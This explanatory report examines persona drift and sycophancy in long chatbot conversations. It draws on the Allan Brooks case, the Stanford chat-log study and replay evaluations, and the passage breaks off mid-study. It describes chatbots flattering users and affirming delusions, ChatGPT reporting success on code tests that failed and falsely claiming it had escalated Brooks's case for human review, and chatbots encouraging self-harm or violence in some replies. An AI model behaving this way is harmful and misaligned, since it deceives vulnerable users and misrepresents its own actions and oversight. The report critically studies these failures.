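# Persona drift in long chatbot conversations under user reinforcement

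## What are persona drift and user reinforcement?

Persona drift is a gradual change during a conversation in the character a chatbot presents, meaning its positions, tone, expressed values and description of itself. The term covers only changes that nobody explicitly requested. For example, a chatbot has drifted if it doubts a user's theory of gravity at first but calls the user a genius two hundred messages later, without having been given better evidence. User reinforcement covers the ways users reward a chatbot's replies, from typing "thank you" to clicking a thumbs-up button. This report discusses the two together because the best-known examples of drift involve chatbots that came to affirm grandiose or delusional beliefs in users who welcomed the affirmation.

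### Where a chatbot's character comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers in the model, called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting how books, web pages, forum threads and computer code continue.

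To predict human writing well, a language model needs some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama. To continue the speech well, a language model needs something like a model of Obama. A pre-trained model can therefore write in the voice of a great many characters, or personas.

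Post-training selects one of these characters. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the weights so that the Assistant's lines better match what the developers want. The usual methods are further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good conduct (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*). The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful default character that most people know from ChatGPT or Claude. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account explains. If it is roughly right, though, the other characters are still available after post-training, and the text of a conversation can bring them out.

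That text, called the context, is everything the model reads before it replies, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), all earlier messages and any stored memories. The model computes p(next token | context; θ), where θ stands for the weights. An ordinary conversation changes the context but not θ. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) explains that the model keeps no state from one call to the next, so the software has to resend the whole conversation every time the user writes. Most of what products advertise as memory consists of notes that the software stores outside the model and adds to the context when they seem relevant. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software may drop the oldest part or replace the history with a summary (compaction).

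An invented six-message conversation shows where drift would occur. A user writes that he has found a formula that predicts earthquakes from tide tables. The chatbot replies that many such formulas have failed and that he should test his against ten years of earthquake records. Instead of running the test, he thanks the chatbot for being the first to take him seriously and says he feels they are close to something historic. The chatbot answers that his persistence is rare and that the formula may well be important. He writes that he knew it would understand. The chatbot then calls the formula a breakthrough and offers to draft a letter to the national geological survey.

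For the first reply, the model's input was the system prompt and one message. For the last, it was the system prompt and five messages, including two full of gratitude and one of the model's own that was already close to agreeing. The conversation had added no earthquake data, and the model's weights had not changed. If the user pasted his opening message into a fresh chat with no stored memories, the model would compute the same probabilities as it did the first time, with the same tendency towards caution, though the wording might differ because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Whether praise really changes replies this much is an empirical question, and the example assumes it does only to show what changes and what stays fixed.

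### Three things researchers call drift

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from one phrase doing several jobs.

"Persona drift" can mean a chatbot's loss of its assigned role. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, an experiment that later papers often cite. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. In each round, they replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed probe question and used a short program to score the answer between 0 and 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. Averaged over 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually began to follow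 the other speaker's prompt, which Li and colleagues had not expected.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a smaller Llama model, they added up the attention weights that fell on the system prompt, π(t) = Σ α(t,i), where i runs over the prompt's tokens and t is the current position. π(t) held roughly steady within each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas it would have declined smoothly if attention were spread evenly over the growing text. They noted that this showed only that the drift and the decline in attention to the prompt occur together.

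The earlier models are long obsolete, but newer ones still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Repeating the full role description at intervals cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, and corrections tailored to the behaviour that had slipped cut it by 87%, but no method eliminated it. The same four models also rated the conversations, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

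Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" differently, to mean a departure from the default Assistant persona into uncharacteristic behaviour, which they track along a direction in the model's internal activity. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) likewise defines persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified, but cites Li and colleagues as evidence for it. That citation is slightly misleading, because the two kinds of drift can run in opposite directions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a test in which three models played a sarcastic character and a cold one for 100 turns. Both characters moved back towards each model's own default, and the cold one grew more empathic, so the models became more like the Assistant as they lost their roles.

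What follows is mainly about chatbots moving towards the user's stance. A stance is a position on a claim, such as the user's claim that he has made a discovery. In Natangelo's example, a chatbot states that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. Three turns later the user says he thinks they do, and the chatbot concedes that he may be right, although he has offered only his opinion.

Role loss may make a chatbot more likely to accept a user's false claims. System prompts often include an instruction to challenge such claims, and if system prompts lose influence as the conversation gets longer, the chatbot may stop following it. Departure from the Assistant persona is more directly connected to siding with the user, since a chatbot that announces it has awakened and chosen its user as a prophet has done both. But either can happen without the other. A chatbot can come to endorse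 a crank theory while staying courteous and well organised, so a test of whether it still sounds like the Assistant could miss the change. It can also turn mystical with a user who finds mysticism tiresome, leaving the persona without moving toward the user's views.

Some changes of stance are justified and do not count as drift. People correct chatbots, often rightly, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "nuanced question" when a model should defer to a user who challenges it. Natangelo's criterion is that a revision should be explicit and come with a rationale and any new evidence. If the earthquake enthusiast had tested his formula against the records and found that it worked, a warmer reply would have been a justified change of stance. One useful check is whether the chatbot would have given the same reply to the same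 facts from a user who showed no preference for either answer.

Requested role-play also falls outside the definition. A chatbot that plays an oracle because the user asked for one is following the request. The distinction becomes less clear when the scene goes on for days and the chatbot, still playing the oracle, starts to answer questions about the user's real job or medication. The user didn't request that, so from that point it makes sense to call the behavior drift.

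### Approval, feedback and reward

The word "reinforcement" invites a mistake. A user who praises a chatbot is not thereby training it, and three different things need three names.

*Conversational approval* is the praise, thanks, affection or continued engagement that a user gives inside the chat. It becomes part of the context and can influence the next reply, but it does not change the model's weights.

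*Recorded feedback* is a signal that the developer stores, such as a thumbs-up click or a choice between two replies. The click itself usually adds nothing to the text that the model reads next, so it may not change the current conversation, but it can still matter months later.

*Training reward* is the score that reinforcement learning uses to change a model's weights. Sharma and colleagues describe how human preferences usually become a reward. Crowd-workers compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score highly with the preference model. The crowd-workers may never have had a long conversation with the chatbot.

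One act can fall under two of these headings. If a user stays in a chat for three hours, that is conversational approval, and if the developer logs the three hours as a sign of satisfaction, it is also recorded feedback. It becomes part of a training reward only if the developer uses the log for that purpose.

### Sycophancy, delusional spirals and "AI psychosis"

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the evidence or the user's interest warrants. It can appear in a single reply. When Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots from 2023 to comment on an argument, the comments were more favourable if the user had said that he liked or had written it. A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic throughout a conversation without drifting. Drift requires a change in the chatbot's stance as the conversation proceeds, and growing sycophancy is one such change.

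A delusional spiral occurs when a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief over time in conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the user, who becomes "dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs" after extended chats. The spiral includes both this change in the user's conviction and any drift in the chatbot.

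Newspapers usually call the result "AI psychosis". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* defines psychosis, in clinical use, as a syndrome of seriously distorted reality, mainly delusions or hallucinations. The popular term is not a diagnosis, and Stanford clinician Ashleigh Golden pointed out that no clinical diagnostic manual contains it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) add that it does not directly match any existing category, and that the available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), who read the chats of 19 affected users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom.

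The label also covers quite different cases. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous complains that it is now applied to any case in which AI plays a part. He and his colleagues instead distinguish cases by the AI's role: a catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of them, an amplifier of an existing illness, a co-author of a developing story, or merely the object of the delusion, as radios and televisions have been before.

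Clinicians have nonetheless begun to use the term in research. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that classified 28 of 215,712 mental-health patients, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. In 64% of those cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it was rarely a catalyst. The count is rough because the study uses a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, and it covers a single site, leaving out people who never sought care there. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots drift, since many users may see a chatbot slide into flattery without believing what it says.

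### From one chat to a later model

The central question is whether drift remains a temporary effect of the text in front of the model or can find its way into the weights of later models. For the second to happen by way of lasting changes in users' chats, four links would have to hold:

1. **Drift within a chat.** The chatbot's stance moves towards the user's as the conversation goes on, without new evidence to justify the move.
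2. **Persistence across chats.** Some of the change survives the end of the conversation, for instance through stored memories or through text that the user carries into a new chat.
3. **Entry into training data.** The developer collects the drifted replies, or users' feedback on them, and trains on this material.
4. **Change in a later model.** The training alters the weights, so that a new model starts its very first conversation closer to the stances that users welcomed.

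A training feedback loop is a process in which a model's deployed behaviour shapes the data or rewards used to train it or its successors. Evidence for one step in this process is not evidence for the next. A loop could form without any drift persisting across chats, because a transcript can enter the training data even if the user never opens a second chat. But collecting the transcript would not be enough to complete the loop. A developer may discard a drifted conversation, or use it as an example of what to avoid, which would push the next model away from the user's stance.

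## What happened in the reported cases of chatbots affirming delusions?

The public learned of chatbots affirming delusions mainly from users who were harmed and later shared their chats. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto who spent three weeks of May 2025 developing a supposed new branch of mathematics with ChatGPT. He gave The New York Times his full conversation history of more than 5,000 exchanges, in which he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million. DT Next republished the newspaper's investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs the episode day by day, and *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks and how OpenAI responded. Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in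 how the episode is portrayed, but the transcript doesn't depend on his memory.

### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, saw this as a turning point. She said the replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate until then, but now began to flatter him. Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. By Milton's count, ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" 36 messages after his first question about pi.

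Around midnight Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as another person without a formal education. According to DT Next, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times over the three weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

The chatbot's stance had therefore changed within a day, and its claims kept getting bigger after that. ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence after the butler in a running joke with his friends, called the theory "chronoarithmics" and by 8 May was telling him it was worth patenting. Brooks wanted proof, and ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption. When these made little headway, it reported success anyway, and Brooks couldn't read the code. The Times consulted the mathematician Terence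 Tao, who found no merit in the formulas or the programs and said that a language model asked to verify something will often "just cheat".

The invented result led Brooks to believe that he could break the world's encryption and had to warn people. On 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was caught in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. ChatGPT denied it. Two days later he sent disclosure packages that ChatGPT had prepared to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious, and on 17 May it wrote that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". Brooks began checking the street through his curtains. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely eating. His brother told him to snap out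 of it, and ChatGPT produced a long message explaining why Brooks was not suffering from delusions of grandeur.

On 18 May he asked whether Lawrence had become self-aware. The chatbot hedged at first, then claimed that in this thread it was the closest to sentience it had ever been. By then it had changed both its position on the mathematics and its description of itself.

Google's Gemini helped end the episode, but only the second time Brooks consulted it. About a week before the end, he had described his theory to Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May, after astronomers had also ignored his messages about a decoded signal from space, he opened a new Gemini chat. He had realised that his first prompts were leading, so he presented the theory as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance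 he had made the discovery was close to 0%. Brooks spent the next half hour pasting replies between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT replied that none of it was real.

The Times reporters then gave excerpts from the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had. When the excerpt ended with Brooks writing that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The reporters concluded that Gemini had earlier broken the delusion because it received the whole scenario in a single opening message, without the conversation history that had built up the delusion.

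That is plausible, but the test was informal, and Brooks's first consultation with Gemini suggests that the wording of his question mattered too. The reporters also gave Claude and Gemini fewer than 20 messages each time, so both models affirmed the story without three weeks of accumulated text.

Milton writes that Brooks was unwittingly "training" ChatGPT to tell him what he wanted to hear. But his messages changed only the context, and ChatGPT's memory feature added details from his earlier chats to it. The model may already have tended to flatter before he started, since OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update the month before.

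After ChatGPT's admission, Brooks told it to report the matter to OpenAI, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation internally. When he doubted this, it wrote that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who went through more than a million words of the transcript, asked the company about these claims. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT can neither trigger a human review nor see whether automatic flags exist. Adler also mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and died in April 2025.

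ChatGPT's false claims about reporting the incident make its confession look less like a return to accuracy. It agreed that the mathematics was worthless once Brooks was convinced of this, and it told him a report was under way once he wanted one.

When he wrote to OpenAI himself, support explained in its first personal reply how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. The next reply discussed hallucinations and recommended the thumbs-down button. A support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript, so the company arguably could have noticed the spiral without a complaint.

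Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and the therapist he began to see in July did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. He had no history of mental illness, though he told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts after he stopped believing in the discovery. His belief is harder to explain in purely medical terms because several friends who saw the screenshots came to believe in the discovery too.

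Other cases have less to do with discovery. Michigan Public also interviewed a man named James, who was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across Brooks's story. Micky Small, one of the ChatGPT users in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came.

### Nineteen sets of chat logs

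Single cases can't show which features are typical, so Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, collected the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The study isn't fully independent of the press coverage, because journalists referred some participants, several had already appeared in prominent stories, and Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with people.

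Nine logs, about half the total, contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Nine contained discussions of AI sentience, with some overlap between the two groups. Six involved rituals. In one of these, a user pasted a text describing the chatbot's personality into one new chat after another. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

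The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming sentience or expressing isolation. They could not label all 391,562 messages by hand, so they had a Gemini 3 model read each message with the three before it and rate how well each code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. The minimum score for a match was seven for most codes, and nine for those concerning harm and a few others.

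To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's answers. For every code they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random. The model matched the human majority on 77.9% of the messages, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, about 0.489 for these labels. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or roughly the 0.566 that Moore and colleagues report. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The human raters reached only 0.613 among themselves, on a version of the measure for more than two raters, so the vagueness of the categories accounts for much of the disagreement.

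However, the model flagged 116 messages that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority accepted. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, the model found the code in question 49 times and the humans found it 25 times. The published rates are therefore probably too high, and for some codes much too high.

| What the code marks | Average share of messages | Model's flags that humans confirmed |
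| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot invokes awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
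| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Each share is a percentage of the chatbot's or the user's own messages, calculated for each participant and then averaged across participants. This gives each participant equal weight, which matters because one supplied 31% of all the messages and two supplied nearly half.

The figure for sentience claims looks fairly solid. The one for grand significance does not, since the researchers confirmed fewer than a third of the flags they checked. It is tempting to conclude from the last rows that chatbots endorsed delusions more readily than their users did, but a chatbot's message is often far longer than a user's and so has more room for a match. (ChatGPT wrote more than ten words for each one of Brooks's.)

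The March 2026 version of the paper gives two figures for the overall share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, over 80% in the introduction and over 70% in a caption. In a later summary that cites the published conference paper, Moore and colleagues give only the lower figure, which is safer to quote. Even the lower figure covers more than flattery, because it includes messages that merely restate what the user wrote, which any attentive conversation partner does.

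### Affection and longer conversations

All 19 users expressed romantic or friendly affection for the chatbot, and 15 of them expressed romantic interest at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues read this as a sign that chatbots encouraged such beliefs. But the usual rate here is the rate across all the logs pooled. If a few users had romantic chats throughout and the others had hardly any, the ratio would be high even if no single message influenced the next.

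The researchers also asked which messages came before long continuations. For each code they fitted a regression:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (code present) + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length after messages with the code to the remaining length after messages without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was more than two for romantic interest, whether the user's or the chatbot's. Conversations also tended to continue longer after claims of sentience or grand significance.

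A chatbot that declares its love may well keep a user talking. But a conversation may also turn intimate because it has gone on for so long, or a user's loneliness may cause both the length and the intimacy. The regression can't separate these possibilities, because a code that is more common in long conversations will get a positive β₁ whatever the reason. Its only adjustment for differences between users is to widen the error bars. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlations and call for studies that follow users over time.

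One participant died by suicide. Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for self-harm or violence, and confirmed 69 that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 that expressed thoughts of violence against others. In response to the messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In response to the messages about violence, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

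These percentages rest on very few people. Only three users wrote five or more messages of the first kind, and only two wrote that many of the second. The researchers also checked the chatbot's replies less thoroughly than the users' messages. In the validation sample, they confirmed only three of the ten replies that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten flagged for violence, so the true rates of encouragement may be much lower. Even so, a chatbot should never encourage self-harm or violence, and Moore and colleagues are right that even a small error rate can have irreversible consequences.

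### A sample chosen for harm

Moore and colleagues recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them and then excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 logs contain delusions because of how they were selected. The study has no comparison group of users who talked to a chatbot for just as long without harm. It can't show how often chatbots behave like this, or whether sycophancy is more common in harmful chats than in harmless ones. The researchers also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who report such spirals. Their accounts agree with the logs, but many of the interviewees had also supplied logs.

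Most of the evidence also concerns GPT-4o, which accounted for 81.0% of the chats where the researchers could identify the model. GPT-5 accounted for 11.8%. The researchers found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too, but had too little data to say whether it did better or worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI has released newer models since. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have built DelusionEval, which tests other models on real transcripts.

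Two technical choices limit what can be learned about drift from the logs. The researchers left out text that users do not see, such as system prompts and tool output, which can influence replies. They also kept only one branch of the conversation when a user regenerated a reply or edited an earlier message. If a user regenerated a reply until he got one he liked, that reply can look like the chatbot's first answer in the log.

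More importantly, a rate pooled over a whole log doesn't show whether the chatbot's behavior changed. A chatbot that flatters its user in 70% of its messages overall may have started at 20% and increased, or may have flattered at the same rate throughout. The Brooks transcript is better evidence of change because its flattering replies come after ones that Toner judged accurate, but it is a single case.

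### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have drawn into delusion. The most widely used figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly active users show signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs, as The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reported. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.07% would be roughly 490,000 people a week.

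That estimate counts users who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. People with psychosis or mania use ChatGPT too, and many would have been ill without it. The estimate also doesn't distinguish users whose beliefs the chatbot reinforced from those it urged to see a doctor. It may miss cases as well. A man who calmly discusses mathematics he believes is revolutionary might not seem manic in any single message, and in the Brooks transcript ChatGPT recognised the user's distress only after he had realised that his discovery was an illusion.

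Something this rare is hard to count. Suppose OpenAI's figure of 0.01% is right, and 100 messages in every million contain signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would add about 1,000 false alarms to those 100, so small changes in the method could alter the estimate several times over. Moore and colleagues, whose own labelling model flagged too much, advise "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions obtained this way.

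The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026. According to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026), 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or dysfunctional thinking. Psychologists could agree with this without ever having seen such a patient. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% said their patients were using AI, but this is a share of psychologists, not patients, and it includes harmless and helpful uses. The survey also covers only people who are already seeing a psychologist, as PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* points out. Brooks, for example, did not see his therapist until July, when the episode was over.

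Clinical records come closer to actual cases. Moore and colleagues cite a report by Pierre and colleagues of one patient with new psychosis associated with a chatbot. They also cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of case notes from a large psychiatric service, which found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. Neither group analysed transcripts. Like the Vanderbilt count, these reports leave out people who never seek care, and they depend on what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down.

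Estimating a real rate would require a sample of ordinary users, a measure of their beliefs before and after, and access to their conversations. Only the companies hold conversations on that scale. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data on harmful episodes with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a chat took a worrying turn but nobody reported harm.

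## Does a longer conversation by itself change what a chatbot says?

Researchers can't tell from chat logs alone whether a conversation's length changes what a chatbot says. By the five-hundredth message, the user is also more convinced, the subject has changed and the company may have updated the model. To measure the effect of the accumulated text, researchers have to keep everything else the same.

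### The replay method

Researchers usually test this by replaying a finished conversation. They cut the transcript off after one of the user's messages and have a model write the next reply. They repeat this with more or less of the earlier conversation before the same final message. They score each new reply and discard it, so it never affects what comes later. If a behaviour appears in a share r(0) of replies without extra history and r(N) with N extra messages, the effect of those messages is r(N) − r(0). The model's weights and the final message are the same in both cases.

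The software resends the whole conversation at every turn, so an inserted history looks the same to the model as one it wrote. That history can therefore include earlier replies, presented as the model's own, that claim it is conscious.

The method's main weakness is that a better model might never have ended up in that conversation. If a chatbot had kept asking the invented earthquake enthusiast from the start of this report for the ten-year test, it might never have received his message about something historic. In a replay, it would have to answer that message anyway. This can make a careful model look worse than it would be in use. It could also make a model look better, if models disown another chatbot's mistakes more easily than their own.

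Adding messages from a delusional conversation adds delusion as well as length. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add the same amount of neutral text, such as recipes, and the two main replay studies did not do this. They measure the effect of more of the same conversation, which is arguably what matters to a user.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real transcripts from the Stanford chat logs. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, each up to 20 messages long. For every user message in a stretch, a model received the transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour the researchers had picked the stretch for.

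The 16 behaviours fell into five groups: sycophancy, delusional behaviour (such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience), relationship behaviour (such as expressing romantic interest), facilitating harm and discouraging harm. High scores are bad in every group except discouraging harm.

To study context, Moore and colleagues put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each stretch and tested GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. (The abstract doesn't name the model, but 30.0% is GPT-5.4's rate without the extra history.)

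That increase is serious, but the added history may not account for all of it. Only stretches that begin at least 350 messages into a conversation can have 350 messages put in front of them. Moore and colleagues left earlier stretches out of the 350-message test but kept them in the baseline, so the two percentages describe different sets of messages. If, late in a long conversation, users write messages that are harder to answer well, the failure rate would rise even if the history had no effect. The researchers also plotted results using the same stretches at every history length, but only for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence. The self-harm stretches come from only six users.

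Another possibility is that the model simply copies what it sees. A long delusional transcript contains many chatbot replies that endorse the delusion, and a model trained to continue text may produce another. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from depth with a regression:

score = α + β_d · (extra messages / 100) + β_p · (share of earlier chatbot replies with the behaviour / 0.1) + error

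The score is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so β_d is the effect of 100 extra messages on the probability of the behaviour, holding constant how often earlier chatbot replies showed it. By this estimate, 100 extra messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero.

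Moore and colleagues conclude that conversation depth matters beyond what the chatbot said earlier. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because their regression controls for the share of earlier replies that endorse a delusion but not the number. If 80% of the chatbot's replies endorse a delusion, a history of 10 replies contains 8 examples to copy and a history of 200 contains 160. The control has the same value in both cases, so any effect of the extra examples would be attributed to depth. The regression also doesn't control for what the user wrote.

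The null result for sycophancy is more informative than the one for harm facilitation. Sycophancy started at about 21%, so it had room to rise. GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in the first place (0.7% of replies in the violence stretches and none in the self-harm stretches), so a small effect would be hard to detect.

A rise in the delusional group's total could come from more mystical language rather than more agreement with false beliefs. Without extra history, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies but brought up metaphysical themes such as awakening in 41.1%.

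### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

Most of the original conversations took place with GPT-4o, so Moore and colleagues also replayed the stretches to that model. In the delusional group, the share of replies showing the behaviour fell from 86.2% in the original transcripts to 50.3% in the rerun. Relationship behaviour fell from 67.0% to 36.0%, and sycophancy from 62.2% to 35.5%.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the stretches. Suppose a chatbot endorses its user's delusion in a random half of its replies. If a researcher collects only those replies, the rate in the collection is 100%. When the chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate falls to 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Moore and colleagues deliberately looked for stretches in which the behaviour was common, usually the top tenth, so they expected such a fall.

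There are other possible causes. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that made the model more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, and it included at most 20 messages from each conversation, though some had run to thousands. About a quarter of the original replies came from models the researchers couldn't identify. Moore and colleagues warn that their test may therefore understate how often some deployed chatbots behave this way.

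Every model tested scored better than the original transcripts on the four harmful groups, but the way those transcripts were selected nearly guaranteed this. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by about 35 percentage points relative to the rerun, half the 71-point reduction relative to the original transcripts.

### The same history can make one model worse and another better

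Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same simulated conversation history. A researcher created it in September 2025 by talking to ChatGPT as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The conversation has 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens. By the end, the chatbot has named itself Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious, and Lee thinks he has administrator rights over reality.

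The researchers then sent each model 12 test messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. In one message, Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he says his reflection is a malevolent being. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several behaviours. The risk score is the average for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score is the average for challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to outside help and calming the conversation.

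GPT-4o's risk score rose steadily from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. It denied being conscious when asked with no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. With 50 turns of history, it still urged Lee to stay on his medication, but its reason was that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was already 1.65 with no history, and its further rise fell just short of statistical significance.

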